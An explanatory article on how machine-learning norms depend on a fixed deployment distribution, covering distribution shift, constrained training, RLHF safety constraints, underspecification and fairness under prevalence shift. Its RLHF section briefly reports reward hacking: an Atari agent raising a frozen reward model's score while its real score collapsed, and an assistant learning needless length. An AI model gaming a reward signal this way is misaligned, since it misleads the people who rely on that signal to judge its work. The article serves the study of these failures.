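# Norms tied to a fixed deployment distribution in machine learning

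## What it means for a norm to depend on present conditions

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. A norm for such a model is a standard that people want its behaviour to meet. People write norms for the conditions they know, such as the patients a hospital treats this year, the applicants a bank sees, or the requests users now type. When those conditions change, the model may stop meeting the norm, or it may keep meeting a norm that is no longer the right one.

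Norms take different forms. A hospital may require a model that reads scans to have an error rate of at most 5%. A lender may require that, among applicants who would repay, approval rates for two ethnic groups differ by no more than three percentage points. A company that runs an assistant may forbid it to insult people or pass on private information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains rules of this last kind. If a user asks for the home addresses and social security numbers of a firm's employees, the assistant should decline and suggest another way to reach the firm. It should also avoid gratuitous abuse by default, but users can override this rule, for example by asking to be roasted.

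### The parts of a measurable norm

The hospital's and the lender's norms are numerical, and a numerical norm has three parts: something to measure on each case, a distribution of cases over which to average it, and a limit on the result. Write x for what the model sees, y for the right answer, f(x) for the model's answer and ℓ for the size of the error. If P(x, y) is how often each combination of x and y comes up, the norm is

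Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ τ

where the sum runs over all cases and τ is the limit, here 5%. The lender's norm has the same parts, with a gap between two averages in place of one average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, likewise define each requirement on a model as a loss function, a distribution and a threshold.

Everyday statements such as "The model is 95% accurate" give a quantity and a value but don't say which cases were averaged. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Suppose a model misjudges 20% of malignant tumours and 2% of benign ones at every centre. Its error rate is then 0.26 × 20% + 0.74 × 2%, or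 6.7%, at the cancer centres and 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2%, or 3.8%, elsewhere. The model would therefore meet a 5% error limit only outside the cancer centres.

The error rates in that sum are invented, but Van Calster and colleagues also report a real case in which a model's score depended heavily on the choice of test patients. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures in X-rays and scored it by the c-statistic, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.78 on randomly chosen test images. When the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases for age, sex, pain and similar traits, the same model scored 0.67. When they also matched for hospital routine, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it scored 0.52. Much of its apparent skill came from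 the association between fractures and scanners in that set of patients.

Even a figure from a fixed set of test questions is ambiguous in this way. *New Report* (NIST, the US standards institute, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the conditions of use as part of the claim. On this view, a safety figure for a self-driving car applies to certain roads, weather and traffic, and extending it to others requires more evidence.

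### The fixed-distribution assumption

A hospital or bank cares about a model's deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of case comes up where people use the model. If P is the distribution on which developers trained the model or a regulator approved it, and Q is the deployment distribution after conditions change, the fixed-distribution assumption is that Q equals P. The usual way of working relies on this assumption, though few people would defend it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls it the default for the problems the book discusses and gives the example of a cat detector that a company installs in a cat door and never updates.

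In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 tested it on any other data, and some of those also ran the usual test.

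Hutchinson and colleagues were after something wider than the choice of test data. They asked how the question "how will this model work in the place where people use it?" shrinks to a single accuracy figure, and found six assumptions along the way:

- Only the consequences of using the model count, so that consent to the use of data, for instance, drops out.
- The surroundings reduce to inputs and right answers.
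- Once the model has made its prediction, the input no longer matters, so nobody checks which people bear the errors.
- Benefits and harms are numbers, and one person's can offset another's.
- All errors are equally bad. Labelling a photograph of a person as an animal costs the same as confusing two breeds of dog.
- The test data resemble the cases the model will meet.

The last of these is the fixed-distribution assumption. The others are value judgements about what to measure, though papers that report accuracy seldom present them as such. A hospital that adopts "at most 5% errors" makes those judgements too. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that researchers comparing two learning algorithms have good reason to test both on data like the training data. The method becomes a problem when a hospital or a bank borrows it to decide whether to use a model.

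### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Researchers sort shifts by what stays the same, and the sorting rests on a piece of elementary probability. The frequency of a case can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the chance of an outcome given the input, and P(x | y) is the chance of an input given the outcome.

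In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) does not. For example, a hospital may start to receive many more patients over eighty, while a patient of a given age with given readings runs the same risk as before. If the model was already less accurate for these older patients, its average error goes up. The textbook chapter describes an extreme case, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the start-up used samples from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. Among real patients, those with and without the disease would not have differed in those ways.

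In prevalence shift, often called label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, hospitals see more influenza in winter, with the same symptoms. The ovarian tumour calculation assumed this kind of shift, since it kept the error rates for malignant and benign tumours fixed. The actual centres probably differed in other ways too, because every model in the study had a higher c-statistic at the cancer centres. A pure prevalence shift would not change the c-statistic, which is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without.

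Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome or a different right answer. It can happen because the world has changed or because a definition has, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis. EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of the first kind. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the proportion of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's formula was fixed, so its estimates could rise only because the patients looked riskier on paper (they were older, for example), which is covariate shift. That change alone should have raised the death rate, but the rate fell, and the study's researchers pointed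 to better anaesthesia and better care after surgery.

Real shifts tend to be mixed like this, and the conceptual part is the hardest to see. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical world in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures would not reveal the change. A hospital that monitors only incoming patients, and not what happens to them, would likewise be unable to detect a conceptual shift.

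### What a social rule depends on

A rule against insults or passing on secrets does not include an average, but a company can measure compliance by counting violations in a sample of conversations. The rule then has a distribution of conversations and a limit on violations, like any other norm. It also depends on its surroundings through the reason for having it, and counting violations does not capture that dependence.

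The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential 1977 account by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which a norm solves a problem posed by the situation that gives rise to it. In her cases, people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off than necessary, and a norm backed by sanctions fixes this. The economist George Akerlof's analysis of sharecropping is a related example. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to do more than the minimum, so the landlord offers a share of the crop instead. If the landlord gained a cheap way to measure effort, he could pay for it directly, and that reason for sharecropping would be gone even if every farm in the district kept the custom. Similarly, the rule against giving out home addresses makes sense where a stranger can do harm with an address and cannot easily find it some other way.

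Explaining norms by their functions faces serious objections. As the encyclopedia notes, a norm's existence does not show that it serves a purpose. Many norms are harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, and inefficiency alone does not make a norm disappear. Corruption, for example, persists despite the enormous harm it does to society. These objections are strong against a theory of how human customs arise, but they have less force against norms for models, because a developer chooses those on purpose and one can fairly ask whether the purpose still holds. Still, a developer who copies a custom into a model may be copying one that never served anybody well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adopts the functional view for its simulations, in which a technological or ecological shock can make old values obsolete.

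### Broken norms and outdated norms

A norm is broken if the model met it under P but no longer meets it under Q. It is outdated if it no longer serves its purpose under Q, whether or not the model meets it.

EuroSCORE shows how a model can stop meeting a norm that is still sound. Suppose that in 2001 a hospital group had adopted the norm that average estimated risk must lie within two percentage points of actual mortality. The gap was then 1.5 points, so the model passed. Ten years later the gap was 4.8 points and the model would have failed, though surgeons and patients needed accurate estimates as much as ever. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so the model would have met a norm requiring at least 0.75 throughout the decade. A shift alone does not show that anything has failed, as *How Could AI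 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, also points out. Whether something has failed depends on what changed and on what the norm measures.

Moving a model to a new place can make it fail a norm, just as the passage of time can. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease against a checklist. One item required a method that reports uncertainty to return a single answer, rather than a set of possible answers, for more than 70% of patients. Four models met this requirement on UCI, the dataset used for internal testing, but none of those four did on MIMIC, a separate hospital dataset.

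For the opposite case, suppose a hospital allows a prostate-cancer model to raise false alarms for at most 5% of healthy men, because every alarm leads to a biopsy. Then a harmless scan replaces the biopsy, while the patients and their rate of cancer stay the same. The model still meets the 5% limit, but a looser limit would now catch more cancers with little added harm, so the old one has become a mistake. The data about patients and diagnoses don't show this, since Q looks just like P and only the consequence of an alarm has changed. Written rules for assistants can become outdated in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company's August 2026 revision of the Model Spec removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that do not work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI did not suggest that any model had disobeyed the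 guidance.

Violated norms and outdated norms need different remedies. When a model violates a norm, someone has to repair the model, retrain it or stop using it. Retraining a model to comply more strictly with an outdated norm achieves nothing or does harm, and a monitor that tracks only compliance will not detect the problem.

The line between the two depends on how the norm is worded. If the hospital had written "raise an alarm whenever the expected benefit outweighs the harm", the norm would have stayed in force when the scan arrived, and the model would have been in breach of it. This suggests that norms stated as purposes go out of date less often, but they are also much harder to check. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, describes this trade-off. Clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but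 the people who write them fail to foresee every situation, and a model may follow them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. The distinction is still useful because hospitals, lenders and regulators mostly write limits and rules that they can check.

### Why people tie norms to the present

One good reason to write norms for present conditions is that no one can observe any others. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that even if a model had done well in recent tests at dozens of hospitals of every type, those tests would not guarantee good results at the next hospital or show how patients will change. Developers also can't solve the problem by requiring a model to work under every possible Q, because no method can learn the relation between inputs and outcomes in advance if that relation may change in any way at all. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a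 work on the theory of deep learning, describes the field's task as stating and testing assumptions about the shift rather than searching for a shift-proof algorithm.

Present conditions are also the ones people can test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system did very well when compared with ophthalmologists' judgement, and the disease has visible signs, so there is reason to think it detects what it should. The paper would let clinics rely on the system for that task within the scope of the evidence, but would require further studies before it guides treatment in a particular clinic. This norm is tied to known conditions, and it seems better than refusing the system or trusting it everywhere.

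Norms also depend on present conditions because people have to agree on them, a reason that is perhaps underrated. A lender, a regulator and a consumer group want different things, but they can compromise on a limit of three percentage points for a gap in approval rates because they know roughly who applies for loans today and how each possible limit would affect them. It is hard to see how they would agree on a limit for applicants and an economy that none of them can describe.

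These reasons support keeping a norm's number only if its conditions are kept with it. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) calls for the test data, the population of interest and the real use to be consistent with one another, and quotes an older maxim that validation must look to "realistic future circumstances". Some norms are written with their conditions included. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles "during the current period of AI development", reasoning that training is still imperfect and people must be able to find and correct a model's faults. Readers can therefore tell what would have to change before the priority needed to be reconsidered.

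## How ordinary training assumes that conditions stay fixed

Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution, P, because it averages over P. A developer who adds a norm to the training problem usually adds it as another average over P.

### Minimising the average loss

Training uses an error measure ℓ like the one in a measurable norm, called the loss function. The aim is to find the model f with the smallest average loss:

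minimise E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here E_P means the average over cases (x, y), weighted by their proportions in P. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) places this problem at the core of virtually all modern machine learning. A kind of case that makes up a tenth of P counts a hundred times as much as one that makes up a thousandth, so a model that cannot do well on both will tend to do well on the common one.

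Nobody knows P exactly, so developers replace the average over P with an average over N examples:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The replacement also depends on P, because the examples must be independent draws from it. It is risky because a model can fit the quirks of its examples and do badly on new cases. Learning theory describes when this risk is small. A class of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if, for any ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to bring the trained model's average loss within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number needed grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures how flexible the class is. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still starts from this definition.

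The definition requires the result to hold for every distribution P, so the developer need not know what P looks like, but the examples and the new cases must still come from the same P. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, call this the key assumption of supervised learning (learning from examples with known right answers) and add that it is false in many applications. More data reduce the error from having only a sample of P, but not the error from a difference between P and Q. The usual test cannot reveal that difference because its data also come from P.

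### Adding a norm as a constraint

A model with the lowest average loss may still break a norm. The lender's most accurate model, for example, may have too wide a gap in approval rates. Developers can write the norm into the problem as a constraint:

minimise E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] subject to E_P[ v(f(x), y) ] ≤ c

Here v is 1 if the model's answer violates the norm and 0 otherwise, and c is the limit, such as 1%.

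Chamon and Ribeiro give each constraint its own distribution. A lender could set one limit on the average loss over all applicants and another on the average over a single ethnic group. A trained model has to come within ε of the lowest loss that the constraints allow and exceed no limit by more than ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove, for bounded losses, that any class of models learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, from samples of about the same size. In theory, a developer therefore needs little extra data to impose a norm. But the guarantee for each constraint covers only the distribution that its sample came from.

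The theory also allows for norms that must hold on every case, but the guarantee for these norms still depends on P. It covers all cases except a set with probability at most ε under P, and those exceptions could become common later.

To solve a problem with constraints, developers usually fold the norm into the quantity they minimise:

E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + λ · ( E_P[ v(f(x), y) ] − c ), with λ ≥ 0

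The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it works as a price on violations. Training alternates between two steps. The developer's program first adjusts the model to lower the whole sum. It then measures the violation rate v̂ on a sample and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v̂ − c))

where η is a step size. With a limit of 1% and η = 10, a violation rate of 3% raises λ by 0.2, and a rate of 0.4% lowers it by 0.06. The price climbs for as long as the model breaks the norm and falls, possibly to zero, when the model meets it with room to spare.

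A fixed penalty would be simpler, but Chamon and Ribeiro point out that the classical guarantees would then apply to the sum of loss and penalty, so they would not show that the model meets the norm. *AL-CoLe* (2025) refines the method of multipliers and bounds how far a trained model can exceed its limits. It too replaces the true averages with sample means.

P therefore determines the penalty for a violation as well as the measured violation rate. The final λ reflects how hard it was to keep violations under the limit in the training data. No one updates λ after deployment, so a rise in violations has no effect on the model until someone retrains it.

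### Rare cases inside an average

Suppose a company allows its assistant to violate a norm in at most 1% of conversations. Routine cases make up 99.5% of use, and the assistant violates the norm in 0.2% of them. Rare cases make up the other 0.5%, and there it violates the norm 40% of the time. The average is

0.995 × 0.2% + 0.005 × 40% ≈ 0.4%

so the assistant meets the limit comfortably. Now suppose that rare cases rise to 10% of use, perhaps because a new group of customers arrives. The assistant has not changed, and neither has the right answer to any request, so this is a covariate shift. The average becomes

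0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 40% ≈ 4.2%

which is more than four times the limit. The norm would in fact break much sooner, when rare cases reached about 2% of use.

The assistant's overall violation rate of 0.4% is well under the limit, so the multiplier λ falls towards zero and training does nothing to reduce the 40% rate in the rare cases. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch the problem either. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five rare cases and about four violations, two of them from the rare cases. Someone who read those four conversations might notice a pattern, but the average would still be well under the limit.

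A separate constraint on the rare cases, with its own distribution, would expose the problem immediately. However, the developer needs to have thought of the category beforehand and to have enough examples of it. The constraint also assumes that the mix of cases within the category stays fixed, and that mix can change.

### Training on human feedback

Developers of assistants use a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends on r(x, a) − r(x, b). The developer then trains the assistant π to raise its average score:

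maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · (distance of π from its earlier version)

The average is over prompts x from a distribution D and the assistant's responses y to them. The number β sets how strongly training discourages drift from the earlier version.

Several distributions take the place of P here. The developer chooses the prompts in D. The reward model has its own training distribution, made up of the prompts, responses and raters in the comparisons. The responses in the average come from the assistant, so they change during training. A reward model trained on one version's responses then has to score another version's, so the fixed-distribution assumption can fail before anyone uses the assistant.

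*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which this happened. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train an agent from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar hypothetical example for assistants. Raters may prefer detailed answers because short ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model may then reward length itself. An assistant trained against that model learns to write needlessly long answers. The penalty on drift is partly meant to keep responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

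Developers can add a safety norm to this procedure as a constraint. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score C is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They began with a strict requirement that no response to any prompt should have a positive cost. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

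E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is and a multiplier enforces it during training. This is a much weaker norm than the original. A harmful response with a cost of 4 passes if a harmless one with a cost of −5 offsets it, and the prompts in D determine how often each kind comes up.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and adjusted the mix of prompts at the start of each. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful responses, and added these to the mix. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Both figures are averages over an evaluation set that the researchers assembled from prompts for 14 categories of harm, public datasets and a tenth of the attack prompts. Ordinary users send a different mix, so the share of harmful responses they get could be lower,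 because most of them ask for nothing harmful, or higher if they find new attacks.

| Part of the procedure | What it averages over | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost models | Prompts, responses and raters in the comparisons | The assistant starts to write in a new style |
| Training for reward | The developer's prompts and the assistant's responses | Users bring new kinds of task |
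| Safety constraint | The same prompts and responses, scored by the cost model | Harmful requests become more common |
| Final evaluation | The evaluation prompts | Users find attacks that the set lacks |

### A guarantee and its stated assumption

Safe RLHF trains a model to satisfy a constraint but does not guarantee that the finished model meets it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) provided such a guarantee with a method called HC-RLHF.

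The method first splits the prompts into two parts. It uses one part to train a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a safety margin must stay within the limit. The other part is for a safety test. The candidate answers those prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a standard statistical formula gives an upper bound on the true average cost:

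upper bound = sample mean + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the chosen risk of error δ. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may keep the old model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, δ is 10%, the sample mean is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 4. With 400 test prompts, the upper bound is about −0.04, so the candidate passes. With 100 prompts and the same mean, the bound is about 0.22, so the candidate fails because the smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty.

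Chittepu and colleagues proved that the method returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, provided that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples. The guarantee applies to the average cost that the cost model assigns to responses on prompts from the training distribution. It does not limit the harm of any single response, and any errors in the cost model carry over to it.

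They also state that the guarantee assumes a stationary prompt distribution, meaning that users send the same mix of prompts as in the training data. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common than in training, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. The first possibility repeats the rare-case example. A model could pass the safety test with high confidence and exceed the limit a month later without contradicting the proof.

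The researchers ran the method 30 times with δ set to 10% and never got an unsafe model. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of avoiding one in all 30 runs, so the result supports the guarantee. It doesn't show whether the guarantee holds when the prompts change, because the researchers studied only the stationary setting.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That should make it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones. But the distribution of costs still depends on which prompts the model receives.

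### Models that training cannot tell apart

Cases that never occur under P raise a more basic difficulty than rare ones. Suppose every request for a home address in the training data is in English. Model f refuses such requests in any language, while model g refuses them in English but reveals the address when asked in Welsh. The two models give the same answer on every case that P can produce.

Their average losses must then be equal. The difference between them is

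Σ P(x, y) · [ ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y) ]

and every term in the sum is zero. If P can produce the case, the models agree and the bracket is zero. If it cannot, P(x, y) is zero. The same argument applies to the violation rate, so f and g satisfy the same constraints and lead to the same updates of λ. A larger sample from P would not separate them either. But if 3% of requests under Q ask for an address in Welsh, f never gives one out and g does so in 3% of conversations.

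Other factors, such as the model's design, its starting values and the order of the examples, determine which of the two a developer gets. These may well favour f, since "refuse" is a simpler rule than "refuse except in Welsh", but the training loss is no evidence that the developer got f. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) similarly argue in *Norms at a Price* that reward training fits a norm only where someone scores the behaviour.

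In practice, P seldom gives a kind of case a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. If Welsh requests for addresses were one in a million under P, the violation rates of f and g would differ by 0.0001 percentage points, far too little to matter in training.

### The underspecification experiments

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P. They tested real models of this kind and found that they can behave differently outside P.

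The researchers trained the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as starting values and the order of examples. If misleading data were the only problem, all the copies should fail in the same way under new conditions. Differences between the copies would show that the training procedure had not determined their behaviour under those conditions.

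In an image recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The standard deviation rose much less for some other changes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it was about twice that on ordinary photographs.

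The medical results are more relevant to norms. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Calibration, the match between estimated and actual risk, was nearly identical for two of the copies on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A hospital with a calibration norm could have approved either copy, with no way of knowing which would still meet the norm after the hospital changed cameras.

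Training can also leave a model's adherence to social norms underspecified. The team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment figures, and found correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that scored about the same on the test would therefore have differed widely in how well they followed a rule against relying on gender stereotypes.

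Simple models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also fitted a textbook model of an epidemic to simulated early case counts. The model has an infection rate β and an average length of illness D, but early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 a day. The standard equations predict that about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. Early case counts alone cannot show which forecast is right, however many are collected.

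In a later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the training procedure enforces. A norm that exists only in a policy document is a requirement that training does not enforce.

These experiments used models that are now old, but later work has found the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models for language assistants. They had similar accuracy on familiar comparisons but disagreed on other data, and the disagreement tended to grow as an assistant was trained against one of them. A safety constraint that relies on a single learned cost model may have the same weakness. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that a recent framework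 for comparing models still omits this source of variation.

The most recent result concerns a fairness norm. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean English recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate speech collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar kind of recording did worst. For Black speakers in a third dataset, the error rates spanned 4.68 points, although the usual margin of error for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. One run could therefore meet a limit on the gap between ethnic groups while another run from the same recipe exceeded it. The study covers only English and one family of models,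 so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

### The case for the assumption

The best argument for assuming that conditions stay fixed is that no method can prepare a model for every possible Q. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a short proof. Suppose that Q includes cases that P never produces, and that two worlds differ only in the right answers to those cases. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any learning method returns the same model in both. Wherever the right answers are opposite, that model is wrong in one of the worlds.

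A guarantee about Q therefore needs some assumption linking P and Q, and the simplest is that Q equals P. Some methods use a weaker assumption. They train for the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of for P alone, and assume that Q lies in that set. The proof justifies making an assumption, but not leaving it unstated. Chittepu and colleagues state theirs, so a company that uses their method knows to check whether its users' prompts still resemble the training prompts.

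Developers can also make the assumption less demanding by widening P. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested this for reward models in 2018, and today's large models learn from very broad mixtures of data. An assistant trained on address requests in fifty languages leaves far less room for a model like g. But every kind of case still has a weight, so a broad mixture can include a case but give it almost no influence. Developers also find it hard to say exactly which conditions a huge mixture covers. When Ginjala and colleagues moved to 960 hours of more varied speech, the effect of the seed shrank on most measures but did not vanish.

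Finally, developers can retrain a model on recent data, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a move towards training reward models repeatedly instead of once at the start. This works well if change is slow. In the rare-case example, suppose the share of rare cases grows from 0.5% by 0.1 percentage points a month. After a year it is 1.7% and the violation rate is about 0.9%, still within the limit, so yearly retraining would be enough. If the share jumps to 10% in a week, the assistant exceeds the limit until someone notices and retrains it. Retraining would then help because the new sample's violation rate of 4.2% would raise λ, so the rare cases would finally affect the model. Retraining is less dependable where the model's own decisions alter the data, since each new version can change the data again.

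## Working out which norms survive which changes

A hospital or a lender can often use a little algebra to check whether a change threatens its norm, by breaking the norm into the quantities that determine it and seeing which of them the change affects. This can be faster than retraining the model, which requires new cases with known outcomes that may take months to collect. Norms about equal treatment are a good first example, because three of them sound alike but respond very differently to the same change.

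### Three norms of equal treatment

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients for a follow-up scan and wants it to treat two groups of patients equally. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. The hospital could adopt any of these norms:

- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR.
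- Equal acceptance rates, or demographic parity: the model flags the same share of each group. For a lender, a flag would be an approval.
- Equal predictive values, or predictive parity: the same share of flagged patients is ill in each group.

The lender's limit on approval gaps among applicants who would repay belongs with the first of these, since it compares the groups' TPRs.

### When illness becomes more common in one group

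Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied prevalence shifts that differ between groups. They assume that a group's prevalence π, the share of its members who are ill, may change while P(x | y, A) stays fixed, where A is the patient's group. This is the usual definition of prevalence shift applied to each group separately. Group sizes can change too.

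Equal error rates stay equal under this assumption. The model's output depends only on the patient's data and group. If the ill patients in a group have the same mix of data as before, the model flags the same share of them, so the TPR does not change. The same is true of healthy patients and the FPR.

The acceptance rate combines ill and healthy patients, so prevalence enters it directly:

acceptance rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

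For each point that prevalence rises, the acceptance rate rises by TPR − FPR points. The predictive value is the flagged ill patients as a share of all flagged patients:

predictive value = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose each group has a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 and a prevalence of 0.2. The model flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%, of each group, and 67% of the flagged patients are ill, so all three norms hold. Then prevalence in one group doubles to 0.4, perhaps because a new factory pollutes the district where most of its members live. The model now flags 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%, of that group, 14 points more than in the other group. The predictive value in that group rises from 67% to 84%, but the two groups still have the same error rates.

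The change also affects other norms. The model's share of wrong answers in the affected group rises from 12% to 14%, because it is wrong more often on ill patients than on healthy ones. If the model also gives each patient an estimated risk, the estimates become too low. The group's odds of illness rise from 0.25 to 0.67, and by Bayes' rule each patient's odds rise by the same factor, so a patient whose true risk was 50% now has a risk of 73%.

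Asiaee and Aryan checked their formulas in a simulation. As they varied prevalence, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points, while the gap in acceptance rates ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points, as the formula predicted. But they had built the simulated shift to satisfy their assumption, so the result confirms the algebra without showing how often real populations change in this way. They consider the assumption most plausible when people's exposure to a risk changes. It would fail if the hospital began to see milder cases of the same disease, since those are harder to detect. The assumption also failed across the ovarian tumour centres discussed earlier.

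### Exceptions

Equal acceptance rates can survive a prevalence shift, but only by a kind of luck. Let s be TPR − FPR in a group, and let Δπ be the change in its prevalence. If acceptance rates are equal both before and after the shift, subtracting one equation from the other gives

s₁ · Δπ₁ = s₂ · Δπ₂

Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a model cannot keep equal acceptance rates when prevalence changes unless it is no better than chance in both groups, so that both values of s are zero, or the changes in the two groups happen to balance. In the example, s is 0.7 in both groups, so the changes balance only if prevalence changes by the same number of points in each. A model that is better at separating ill patients from healthy ones has a larger s, so a given shift in prevalence opens a wider gap in acceptance rates.

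They also remark that equal acceptance rates survive if prevalence changes by the same proportion in both groups. That is true only if the groups have the same FPR. Suppose the second group has a prevalence of 0.4, a TPR of 0.54 and an FPR of 0.04, so the model flags 24% of it, the same share as in the first group. If prevalence doubles in both groups, the model flags 38% of the first and 44% of the second.

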